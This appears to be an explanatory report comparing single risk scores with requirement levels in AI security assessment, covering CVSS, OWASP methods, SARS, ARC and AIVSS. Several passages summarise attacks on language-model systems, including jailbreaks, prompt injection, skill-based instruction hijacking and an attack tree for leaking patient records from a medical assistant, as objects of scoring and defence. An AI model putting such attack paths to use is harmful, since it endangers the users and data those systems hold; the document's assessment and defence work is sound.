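# Requirement levels and single risk scores in AI security assessment

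## What an AI security assessment reports

An AI security assessment examines an AI system, or a product that contains one, to find out how an attacker could misuse it, what damage would follow, and whether the existing protection is enough. The system may be a language model behind a chat window, an agent (a model that can call software tools and act through them) or a robot. The assessment produces many separate findings, but the people who requested it usually want a summary. Some assessors combine the findings into one number, such as 7.2 out of 10. Others state how much protection the system needs for each relevant security property and whether it has it. Each form omits different information, which readers cannot recover from the summary alone.

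### What the assessor holds, and who needs it

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines four terms that are useful for describing what an assessment finds. A vulnerability is a weakness in the design, implementation, integration or operation of a system. A threat is a harmful event that the weakness makes possible, an attack is a deliberate act by an adversary, and a defence is any control that prevents, detects, corrects or compensates. The risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar list for information systems in general: threat sources and events, vulnerabilities and the conditions that favour them, impact, and likelihood.

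Much of an AI security assessment depends on who the attacker is. Natanzi and Tang distinguish seven kinds of attacker, ranging from a member of the public who can only type prompts, through someone who controls a web page the system will later read, to an insider with access to logs and deployment settings. The assessor then needs test results. Some come from red-teaming, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as people or automated systems playing the adversary to find weaknesses. Evidence about controls takes more varied forms. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalog from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) ask for documentation, test reports or process descriptions, depending on the measure. A test report has to describe the test data and set-up as well as the result.

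The material in an AI security assessment informs at least four decisions. A development team has to decide which failures to repair first, and *CART* (2026), a red-teaming method for language models, gives each failure it finds a priority from P0 to P3. Buyers and journalists want to compare products. For readers like these, the Systemic Risk Index in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) grades 18 models from 19 public benchmarks. Someone has to approve or refuse a deployment, and Poretschkin and colleagues designed their documentation to support the conformity assessment in the European Commission's draft AI regulation. Legislators and heads of security have to set duties in advance. The EU AI Act does this with four risk tiers and binding obligations for high-risk systems, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework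 (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026).

Teams need a ranking to decide which problems to repair first. A ranking is little help in deciding whether to approve a product, because the safest of several products may still be unsafe. That decision requires a yes or no judgment against a standard.

### Severity, risk and the forms of output

Severity is how easily someone can exploit a weakness and how much harm that would do, leaving out any particular owner's circumstances. Risk is the likelihood and size of harm for a particular system in use. People often confuse the two. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity score for software flaws, is published by FIRST, an association of incident response teams. It starts from a "base score", and a heading in FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) reads "Measures Severity, not Risk". Base scores describe a worst case on no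 particular system, according to CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. The score fits a deployment only after someone adds information about current threats and the owner's environment.

In AI systems, severity and risk can differ widely. Natanzi and Tang point out that a string of text may be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own safety policy, produces forbidden text in the chatbot, but in the agent it can become a command to read, send or delete. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, therefore assesses risk separately for each deployment architecture. It also scores every threat as it stands before the owner adds any mitigations.

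An aggregate score is one number computed from several judgements or measurements about a system or a weakness. A requirement level is a category of how much protection is required, with defined duties or tests attached. The CVSS rating "High", which covers scores from 7.0 to 8.9, is a severity band (a named range of scores) rather than a requirement level, because it has no duties attached. A risk profile is the uncombined set of results for one task in one environment, with one result for each threat or security property.

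Under NIST's rules for US federal systems, agencies turn a small profile of ratings into a requirement level. They rate each system as low-impact, moderate-impact or high-impact for confidentiality, integrity and availability (NIST, 2006). They then take the highest of the three ratings as the impact level of the whole system, a step that *Selecting Security Control Baselines* calls the high water mark. In Special Publication 800-53B, NIST (2020) provides one baseline of security controls for each impact level, so a high-impact rating gives the agency a specific list of controls to install and check.

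### Five ways to combine ratings

Suppose an assessor rates a system on several dimensions, with values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, where higher values are worse. Most schemes use one of five rules, or apply one rule on top of another.

$$\text{Weighted sum: } w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n, \quad w_i \ge 0, \quad w_1 + \dots + w_n = 1$$

$$\text{Product: } x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_n$$

$$\text{Highest value: } \max(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

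$$\text{Lowest value: } \min(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

$$\text{Lookup table: } T(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

In the last of these, $T$ is a grid that the designer filled in by hand, with an answer for every combination of values.

The rules differ most in compensation, which is how far a good result on one dimension can offset a bad one on another. The highest-value rule allows none. A weighted sum allows it at a fixed rate, so with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a drop of one point on the first dimension cancels a rise of one and a half points on the second. A product allows it in proportion, so halving one value cancels a doubling of the other, and a single zero makes the whole score zero.

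The effect of the lowest-value rule depends on whether high scores are bad or good. If high scores are bad, one good result overrides all the others, which makes sense only if an attack needs every condition at once, as when a burglar needs both the key and the alarm code. If high scores are good, the rule selects the worst result, as the highest-value rule does when high scores are bad. A lookup table lets good results offset bad ones in whichever cells its designer chose.

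In an invented example, a public chatbot scores 9 out of 10 for ease of attack, because anyone with a browser can try to attack it, and 2 for harm, because it has no tools and holds no private data. A payment agent scores 3 for ease of attack, because few outsiders can reach it, and 8 for harm, because it can move money.

| Rule | Chatbot (ease 9, harm 2) | Payment agent (ease 3, harm 8) | Rated worse |
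|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.5 ease and 0.5 harm | 5.5 | 5.5 | Neither |
| Weighted sum, 0.6 ease and 0.4 harm | 6.2 | 5.0 | Chatbot |
| Weighted sum, 0.4 ease and 0.6 harm | 4.8 | 6.0 | Payment agent |
| Product | 18 | 24 | Payment agent |
| Highest value | 9 | 8 | Chatbot |
| Lowest value | 2 | 3 | Payment agent |

If $w$ is the weight on ease of attack, the chatbot's weighted sum is $2 + 7w$ and the agent's is $8 - 5w$. The sums are equal when $w$ is one half. The chatbot ranks first at higher weights and the agent at lower ones, and the ratings give no basis for deciding which weight is right.

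Changing how the ratings are weighted does not change which safeguards each system needs. For an attacker who can only send prompts, Natanzi and Tang list refusal training, output filters, rate limits and monitoring for abuse, which suit the chatbot. For tools that act on the world, such as the payment agent, they recommend the narrowest permissions that the task allows, limits on transactions, human approval of high-impact operations, and logs. Swapping the two lists would not work, because the chatbot has no transactions to approve and a filter for offensive language would not stop a transfer to the wrong account. A manager who receives only the combined scores, whether 5.5 for both systems or 6.2 and 5.0, cannot tell which safeguards to buy, but could tell from the separate ratings, (9, 2) and (3, 8).

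### Why adding ratings needs a justification

The arithmetic above treats a 9 and a 2 as quantities. Psychologists have long asked whether such ratings are quantities. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), the standard treatment, sorts scales by how far one can renumber them without losing what they express.

On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness or a rating of "low, medium, high", only the order has meaning. Any renumbering that keeps the order is equally valid, so 1, 2, 3 could be 1, 5, 100. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius or calendar dates, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The permitted renumberings have the form $x' = ax + b$. A ratio scale, such as length, money or counts, also has a true zero and permits only multiplication by a constant. *Statistics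 and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the principle Stevens drew from this, that one should use only statistics that come out the same under every permitted renumbering. An ordinal scale therefore allows a median, but a mean requires at least an interval scale.

The principle applies to the invented pair. Nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 on the harm scale is as big as the step from 8 to 9, so the ratings are ordinal until someone does. Squaring them keeps their order but changes the equal-weight tie to 81 + 4 = 85 for the chatbot and 9 + 64 = 73 for the agent. Taking square roots also keeps their order, but gives about 4.41 for the chatbot and 4.56 for the agent. The same ordinal information is therefore consistent with the chatbot being worse, the agent being worse, or a tie.

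Multiplying scores has an even stricter requirement, which is that the scales have a true zero. If the harm scale started two points higher, with the chatbot at 4 and the agent at 10, the products would be 36 and 30 instead of 18 and 24, and the order would flip. A probability and a sum of money both have a true zero, and their product is the expected loss. *CORTEX* (2025), a risk score for AI systems in operation, starts with likelihood times impact, then adds a curve and several modifiers before sorting the result into tiers.

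The highest-value rule uses only the order of the values, but it compares values across dimensions, so the dimensions must share a common scale. If the designers of the harm scale had labelled the agent's 8 as a 10 and the ease scale had stayed the same, the agent would have ranked above the chatbot. NIST's scheme uses a common scale by rating potential impact for all three security objectives in the same three words. A lookup table assumes the least about the scales because its designer judges each combination directly, but two dimensions with ten values each require a hundred judgements.

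Ordinal scores can still be averaged. Stevens conceded that means of ordinal data often lead to "fruitful results", but warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Statisticians have attacked his whole typology of scales. Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* argues that people who apply it fail to address the classical criticisms and ignore decades of work in data analysis. It is reasonable to expect anyone who adds scores to justify doing so. They might tie each step to something measurable, such as hours of attacker effort or money lost, and explain why a point on one scale is worth a given number of points on another. Even interval scales need this comparison, because doubling the numbers on one scale has the same effect as doubling its weight. If they can't justify the weights, they can at least recompute the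 result under other plausible ones.

### Compensation in working schemes

The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), is a weighted sum of ordinal ratings in pure form. It rates "skills", add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. A language model gives each skill a whole number from 0 to 3 for instruction hijacking (IFR), data sensitivity (DG), irreversible actions (AI), spread of harm (BR) and chaining with other skills (CA). Then

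$$\text{SARS} = \frac{2\,\text{IFR} + 1.5\,\text{DG} + 1.5\,\text{AI} + 2\,\text{BR} + 2\,\text{CA}}{2.7}$$

The 2.7 scales the result to a range of 0 to 10. The verdict is Benign for scores up to 3.9, Suspicious from 4.0 to 6.9, and Malicious from 7.0. The designers gave the heavier weights to the three dimensions they regard as the main drivers of risk. *SkillVetBench* (2026), which uses the same score, calls the weights a design choice, not a fitted parameter.

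The formula lets low ratings offset high ones to a large degree. A skill with the top ratings for instruction hijacking and data sensitivity, and zeros elsewhere, scores 10.5 divided by 2.7, or 3.9, and receives a verdict of Benign. The top data sensitivity rating covers private keys and health records. Real skills with that exact combination may be rare, but a reader could not identify one from the verdict.

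Liu and colleagues designed ARC to prevent this. An organisation rates its own agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 or full autonomy puts the agent in the High tier. Liu and colleagues also use the average rating to separate Medium from Low, but under the rules as written it never affects the tier, because an agent is Low only if every rating is 1, and any 2 makes it at least Medium. The drawback of ARC is that the High tier groups together very different agents. Long-term memory alone earns a 3, so a read-only assistant that remembers past sessions is in the same tier as an agent that scores 3 on all twelve dimensions.

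Even with better measurement, averaging lets high scores in one area offset low scores in another. *SkillTester* (2026) averages three pass rates, for abnormal behaviour, permission boundaries and protection of sensitive data. Pass rates come from counts, so adding them is valid under Stevens's theory of measurement scales. Yet a skill that passes every check in the first two groups and only 40% in the third averages 80, which at the default cut-off is labelled Caution rather than Risky. Only the top label prevents this, because it requires an average of 100 and therefore 100 in every group. *AgentCanary* (2026), a test framework for agents, includes usefulness in the same weighted sum as safety on tasks where both apply, so good work can offset an unsafe outcome. CART stores answer quality separately for this reason.

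The Systemic Risk Index lets readers see how much the rule matters, on a scale where high means safe. Emmerson and colleagues put each benchmark question to a model in several rewordings and simulated settings. By default they average everything. In the worst-case view each question counts only with its lowest score, and the scores of the 18 models then fall by 14 to 37 points. Even this view averages the minima across questions, so a model can still make up for a terrible answer to one question with good answers to others. For capability the index uses a close relative of the product, a weighted geometric mean of the safety score $s$ and the capability measure $c$:

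$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}(100 - c)^{w}$$

A model that scores 90 for safety and 90 for capability gets 30 at $w = 0.5$, which is the geometric mean of 90 and 10. Their ordinary average would be 50. In a geometric mean, a high input offsets a low one less as the gap between them grows.

### The case for a number and the case for a level

A team with four hundred findings and time to fix thirty can use a single risk score to rank them in seconds. The team can also use the score to check whether this month's version is better than last month's. CART adds up severity, spread of harm, reproducibility and the judge's confidence, and users set the weights to suit local priorities. They may give more weight to severity for a consumer product and to spread of harm for an enterprise system. If the thirty highest-scoring findings include a few mistakes, the team loses some time but little else.

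Limited evidence suggests that risk scores are more reliable for ranking agents than for assigning them risk labels. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a scheme for recording what an agent has authority to do, compared two scoring formulas with different weights. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical order. When the scores were divided into five labels, the two formulas gave an agent the same label only 46% of the time. Both figures are rough because the corpus has only 13 agents, but they are consistent with the paper's advice to use the score for triage and for noticing change, not for certification.

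Readers also infer more from a score than it measures. Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had explored their dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. The respondents were a convenience sample and rated their own understanding, so the second figure is probably, if anything, too high.

A requirement level takes longer to produce than a single risk score, but it specifies what to do. ARC's lowest tier requires documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. The middle tier adds measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring, and the top tier adds outside validation. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) assigns a response to each rank of risk: avoid the highest risks, transfer high ones, reduce low ones and accept the lowest. An engineer can act on any of these without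 knowing how the assessor chose it, and an auditor can check whether the work was done.

Levels also have drawbacks. They don't rank the thirty systems that were all rated High. A system just over a boundary must meet all the requirements of the higher level. Under a high water mark, a system that needs strong protection only for integrity still starts from the high baseline for everything, which is why NIST provides guidance on tailoring the controls afterwards. If a level is derived from a weighted sum, as the SARS verdicts are, good scores on some factors can still offset bad scores on others.

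Keeping the whole profile avoids most of these problems, but it is hard to use in bulk because nobody can sort four hundred profiles by eye. *AURA* (2025), a framework for rating the actions of autonomous agents, scores each action by context and dimension and combines the scores, but it also computes how unevenly the risk is spread. This distinguishes an action with a low average and one or two dominant dangers from one that is mildly risky throughout. Readers can tell from the second number that the combined score obscures a dominant danger, but they have to open the profile to identify it.

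## CVSS: one severity score for a software vulnerability

CVSS turns a description of a software flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. It began in 2004 under a US advisory council, and FIRST has run it since 2005. The scores usually appear beside a flaw's entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and many companies use them to decide which flaws to fix first. FIRST published version 4.0 in November 2023, but the main studies that apply CVSS to language models use version 3.1, from 2019.

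### The version 3.1 formula

An assessor answers eight questions, called metrics, about the flaw. The list of answers is called the vector. Each answer stands for a fixed number, except the answer on scope, which determines the formula used to calculate the score.

| Metric | What the assessor decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where the attacker can strike from | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
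| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success needs conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (if scope changes: Low 0.68, High 0.50) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses the flawed component's security boundary | Unchanged, Changed |
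| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The first four metrics give an exploitability value and the last three an impact value:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$$\text{ISS} = 1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)$$

$$\text{Impact} = \begin{cases} 6.42 \times \text{ISS} & \text{scope unchanged} \\ 7.52\,(\text{ISS} - 0.029) - 3.25\,(\text{ISS} - 0.02)^{15} & \text{scope changed} \end{cases}$$

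If the impact value is zero or less, the score is 0. Otherwise the calculator adds the impact and exploitability values, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope changed, caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place.

For example, a flaw in old versions of Adobe Acrobat let a malicious PDF run the attacker's code. In FIRST's vector for this flaw, the attack is local (AV:L) and simple (AC:L), needs no account (PR:N), requires a victim to open the file (UI:R), leaves the scope unchanged (S:U), and does high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability (H for all three).

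$$\text{ISS} = 1 - 0.44^3 = 0.915, \qquad \text{Impact} = 6.42 \times 0.915 = 5.87$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.55 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.62 = 1.83$$

The sum is 7.71, which rounds up to 7.8, in the High band.

Because the formula adds ease of attack to impact, a high value for one can offset a low value for the other. A Cisco web interface that reveals its server version to anyone who asks scores 5.3, the same as a flaw that lets a logged-in user read everything confidential in a component through a difficult attack. The tie depends on the constant of 0.22 for a Low impact. The version leak would score 5.5 if the constant were 0.25 and 5.2 if it were 0.20, while the data theft would stay at 5.3. All three constants keep None, Low and High in the same order, so that order alone doesn't determine which flaw is worse.

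### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST dropped the formula in version 4.0. The new metrics, including the optional ones on current threats and the owner's environment, allow about 15 million vectors. FIRST sorted these into 270 groups and asked experts to compare vectors that represented the groups. It used the comparisons to order the groups from least to most severe. Experts also decided where in that order each band from Low to Critical should begin, and FIRST then spread the groups in each band across that band's scores.

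The calculator uses interpolation to separate the scores of vectors in the same group. The most severe vector gets the group's full score. For any other vector, the calculator counts how many steps the vector is below the most severe one on each set of related metrics. It converts each count into a share of the score gap to the next group down, then subtracts the average of these shares from the group's score.

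Small disagreements about a vector therefore change the score less in version 4.0. If two assessors score the Acrobat flaw and differ only on whether the attack is Local or Network, their scores under version 3.1 are 7.8 and 8.8. Under version 4.0 (with user interaction coded as "passive" and no damage to other systems), the scores are 8.5 and 8.7. They are closer because both vectors belong to the same group.

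Version 4.0 also removed Scope. Assessors now rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the flaw affects. User Interaction has three values instead of two. New labels show which metrics a score includes, such as CVSS-B for base metrics alone and CVSS-BTE for base, threat and environmental metrics together.

### The Carnegie Mellon critique

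Most of these changes respond to complaints that had built up over years. The best known came from Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018). Their main objections were that FIRST had never justified the formula with data or theory, that the formula multiplies and adds ordinal inputs as if they were quantities, and that organisations use the base score as a measure of risk, which it was never meant to be.

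One of the five, Art Manion, contributed to CVSS. His talk the year before, *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017), described how experts ranked example flaws by severity and the designers then fitted the formula to that ranking. A fitted formula can work well enough if the ranking is good and the fit is close. But constants like 0.62 and 8.22 have no meaning of their own, and outsiders cannot check them without the expert data.

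Manion's figures on severity and risk came from his team at Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center. The team scored a set of flaws under CVSS version 2, first on base metrics alone and then with the optional threat and environmental metrics added. On base metrics, 47% of the flaws were High and 8% were Low. With the optional metrics, 8% were High and 62% were Low. A company that used only the base scores would have treated nearly half of the flaws as urgent.

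Spring and colleagues added in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021) that the metrics don't account for danger to human life, such as from a flaw in a medical device. Their proposed replacement, SSVC, is a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a number.

The maintainers reasonably answer the third objection by saying that they never claimed otherwise. In its documents, FIRST describes the base score as one of several inputs, to be weighed with factors such as financial loss and threat of injury. Sasha Romanosky, one of the original designers of CVSS, later helped to build a separate system, EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. If EPSS covers the likelihood of exploitation, CVSS has to measure only the severity of the flaw.

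Users don't seem to have adopted that division. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 people who score flaws with CVSS and found that 56% use CVSS in risk assessment. Only 55% use the optional scores at work, although 70% would like to adapt the base score with at least one of them.

Version 4.0 partly answers the first two objections. Its ranking is openly based on expert comparison and doesn't rely on Local being worth exactly 0.55. But interpolation still treats one step down on a metric as equal to another, and a published score of 8.5 is still easy to read as a measurement. Version 4.0 also lets assessors record danger to people's safety. Recording it in the supplemental metrics doesn't affect the score, but recording it in the environmental metrics can raise the score.

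### Whether raters agree

A severity score is of little use for comparison if two competent people score the same vulnerability differently. Wunder and colleagues ran a survey in the winter of 2020/21 mainly to find out whether this happens with CVSS version 3.1.

The researchers first asked experienced scorers which metrics cause arguments, and chose Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. They then picked eight real flaws, mostly of very common types, and randomly split the 196 participants into two groups. Each participant scored four flaws from short written descriptions. The participants had used CVSS for six and a half years on average.

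For the Acrobat flaw, about 60% chose Local and 40% Network. Both answers were defensible, because the file arrives over the network but the flaw is in a program on the victim's machine. FIRST's guidance, which is scattered over several documents, favours Local. A similar flaw in Google Chrome split the group about 70 to 30, and the official answer was Network.

The User Interaction metric was hardest to rate for cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a victim's browser run the attacker's script. In the "reflected" kind, the victim has to click a crafted link, and 76% of respondents said that this requires user interaction. In the "stored" kind, the script is already on the website and runs whenever someone visits. FIRST counts visiting the page as user interaction, and 58% of respondents agreed. The answers scored 0.02 on a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

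Participants agreed even less on Scope, and one wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Wunder and colleagues examined Scope on five flaws. Participants split about 60 to 40 on each one, and agreement stayed below 0.1.

How these disputes are resolved can change a flaw's severity band. With the other six answers fixed at FIRST's values, the Acrobat flaw scores 7.8 as Local and 8.8 as Network if scope is unchanged, or 8.6 as Local and 9.6 as Network if scope is changed. The 9.6 score is Critical, and the other three are High.

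Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, along with two new ones included as distractors. Of the 59, 68% changed their severity band for at least one of the repeated flaws. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed, ranging from 34% for the Cisco version leak to 56% for a missing protection on a browser cookie. Ratings went up about as often as down, which looks more like noise than like people learning something in between.

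Using the documentation while scoring helped people follow the official answers more closely, but years of working with CVSS had no effect. About 30% had never read the documentation. The median assessment takes five minutes. One participant admitted to setting Attack Vector to Physical only to force the score down to Low.

Wunder and colleagues chose their metrics because people argue about them, so the disagreement they found is probably above average. Their participants also had less information than an analyst with access to the product. But in an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi (2015), which had 384 participants and used mostly randomly chosen flaws, 38% of the ratings under version 2 still fell in a different severity band from the one in the US National Vulnerability Database. Version 4.0 removed Scope, the metric that did worst, but the 2020/21 data can't show whether people agree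 more on its replacement.

The participants knew about the problem. Some 85% called CVSS inconsistent, and 80% called it useful anyway.

### The curl case

CVE-2024-11053, a flaw in curl, shows how inconsistent scoring can affect the people who have to deal with the result. Curl transfers data over the internet and runs in more than twenty billion installations. Its developers announced the flaw in December 2024. After a redirect, curl could send a password meant for one server to another, but only if the user's file of stored passwords contained a particular kind of incomplete entry. The curl team rated the flaw Low.

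The curl team doesn't use CVSS. It discusses each flaw and picks one of four levels from Low to Critical. But the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) may add a CVSS score when a CVE entry arrives without one, and it gave this flaw 9.1, which is Critical. According to *CVSS is dead to us* (2025) by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, news sites then reported a critical hole in curl. Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3, a figure he had managed to get from the CVSS calculator. Within ninety minutes, CISA changed it to 3.4 without explanation.

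The flaw had been Critical, then nearly Medium, then Low, although curl itself had not changed. Meanwhile, the first score had started to spread. Security scanners raise an alarm when they find a product whose flaw scores above a set threshold, and some companies are obliged by contract to clear such alarms within a fixed number of days. Those contracts in effect turn a severity band into a requirement level, although nobody assessed what the particular installation needed.

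Stenberg's main argument is that a library used in countless ways has no single severity, and that each distributor or user should score the flaw for their own use. This is close to what FIRST recommends. A member of the CVSS working group replied under the post that the group was discussing how maintainers could publish separate scores for each platform, and conceded that analysts sometimes get things wrong. Other readers blamed the mistake on CISA rather than CVSS. They are partly right, but a system meant for thousands of analysts, most of whom don't know the product, has to work even when they spend only five minutes on an assessment.

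The curl team's own method also has a weakness, because outsiders can't retrace how the team arrived at a rating of Low and have to trust the developers' knowledge of their code.

### CVSS applied to attacks on language models

CVSS was designed for flaws in software components, where an attacker crosses a boundary and the owner loses data or services. Some attacks on language models fit this description better than others. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature and rates 52 threats to systems built on language models, using both CVSS 3.1 and the Risk Rating method of OWASP, a non-profit for software security. In OWASP's method, the assessor scores eight likelihood factors and four technical impact factors from 0 to 9. The average of each group is classed as low, medium or high, and the assessor looks up the severity for that combination in a table.

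CVSS and OWASP gave different severities for 23 of the 52 threats. OWASP's was higher for 17 of these. Six threats were Critical under OWASP, and none were under CVSS.

| Threat | CVSS 3.1 | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Using a paid AI service at the victim's expense | 6.9, Medium | Critical |
| Stealing keys that give access to a system | 5.8, Medium | Critical |
| Stealing sensitive text that users have typed in | 3.1, Low | High |
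| Nine kinds of jailbreak | 7.6, High | High for seven, Medium for two |

The same team did both ratings, so different raters don't explain the gap. The methods use different factors. OWASP's includes how much the attacker stands to gain and how hard the attack would be to trace, while CVSS includes whether a user has to take part. The review has no outside measure of harm to show which severity is right, and OWASP's table also gives some odd results. A threat with a likelihood and impact of 5.8 is rated Medium, while one with a likelihood of 6.5 and an impact of only 3.8 is rated High, because the cut-off between medium and high likelihood is 6.

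Tied scores are a more practical problem for anyone deciding what to fix first. Of the 20 jailbreak threats, nine have the same CVSS vector and score 7.6, and another six score 6.4. Moia and colleagues explain that the jailbreaks differ in method but mostly not in impact or difficulty. That may be true, but the score still doesn't help a developer choose among defences against the nine threats tied at 7.6.

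The first row of the table covers an attacker who runs up costs on someone else's account. CVSS 3.1 has no metric for this harm, which need not involve stealing data, altering it or interrupting the service. Moia and colleagues scored the attack as a high loss of availability and a low loss of confidentiality, which was probably the best they could do. OWASP's method includes financial damage among its business factors, but they left those factors out because they vary between companies. The Critical rating therefore does not reflect how much money the victim loses.

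Jailbreaks that produce dangerous text are hard to score for a similar reason: the harm may fall on people with no connection to the system. Moia and colleagues rated all 20 as causing a high loss of integrity. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) covered eight jailbreaks that need no access to the model's internals, and rated three as causing a high loss of integrity, two a low loss and three none.

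That study is the broadest test so far of existing scores on attacks of this kind. It covers 56 published attacks, eight in each of seven classes. Three language models rated the attacks under four schemes, which were CVSS, OWASP's method, SSVC and DREAD, an older scheme that averages five ratings from 0 to 10. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the models' answers and checked the reasoning.

They found that the schemes mostly don't distinguish the attacks from one another. For DREAD they computed the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was below 10% for the damage rating in five of the seven classes, and nearly all the damage ratings were 7, 8 or 9. Only reproducibility varied much, with 21% among prompt injections and 18% among jailbreaks that use the model's internals. The 24 attacks in three of the classes (evading a classifier, extracting data from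 a model, and inferring what it was trained on) have only four different CVSS scores, and within each class the vectors differ only in attack complexity. SSVC put 47 of the 56 attacks in its most urgent category, so switching from scores to categories would not by itself have helped.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the schemes' factors are poorly suited to these attacks. Their numbers are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Similar ratings are a fault only if the attacks really differ in severity, and the study has no independent measure of that. Some of the variation also comes from the procedure. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical OWASP ratings, the researchers asked it for distinct ones, which it then produced.

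They checked the method on nine known software flaws. The models' CVSS vectors matched the official ones for seven, but the models may have seen those vectors in training. The SSVC ratings matched in full for only one. Some of the published CVSS scores are also miscalculated. Two of the eight jailbreaks above are listed at 7.2 (High), but the formula gives 5.8 for their vector, and a third is listed at 5.4 instead of 3.7.

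One response to results like these is to add factors for what CVSS leaves out, as AIVSS does for AI agents. Another is to score whole attack paths, as Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) do in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*. They argue that the problem comes from scoring attacks in isolation. They model a medical assistant and draw a tree for each goal an attacker might have, such as leaking patient records. To reach that goal, the attacker might first take over the channel that carries prompts, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then inject a prompt. They give each step a CVSS exploitability value and use rules for "and", "or" and "first this, then that" to combine the values into one for the whole path. They count the impact once, at the goal.

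This avoids deciding how much a jailbreak compromises integrity, because only the leaked record at the end counts. It also shows where a single control would block several paths. However, the values at the steps are still CVSS constants, which FIRST fitted to the severity of single flaws. They are not probabilities, so a combined figure for a path can suggest which route is easier but not how likely an attacker is to succeed on it.

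## AIVSS: one score for a weakness in an AI agent

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises a flaw's CVSS score according to what the affected agent can do. Its designers at OWASP argue that the same flaw does more harm in an agent than in ordinary software. Their example is an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which lets an attacker slip database commands into an input field. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an autonomous agent with the same flaw could read the database, interpret what it finds and email the data to a competitor.

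A draft appeared at OWASP's Global AppSec conference in November 2025, with version 1.0 due the following year, according to *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). SANS, a security training organisation, described the score at that stage as an average that included the CVSS base score. An average can give a severe flaw in a simple agent a lower score than CVSS alone would. The designers have since changed the formula. Huang (2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. In mid-2026 Spektion, a security vendor, still gave 0.8 as the current version.

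### Ten factors and a formula

The assessor first rates ten characteristics of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxes or on non-critical work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some write access, tightly restricted | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a cloud account |
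| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for lookups and questions | Natural-language prompts drive planning and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Some variation within strict limits | High variation, weak limits |
| Opacity | Full logs | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
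| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | A few limited role changes | Takes on new roles freely while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex group of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

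With $C$ for the CVSS 4.0 base score, $F$ for the sum of the ten factors, $T$ for a threat multiplier and $M$ for a mitigation factor,

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(C + (10 - C)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right)\times M$$

The term $10 - C$ is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum score of 10. The agent factors add a fraction of that gap to $C$, so before mitigation the result lies between $C$ and 10. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and assigns a severity band using the CVSS cut-offs.

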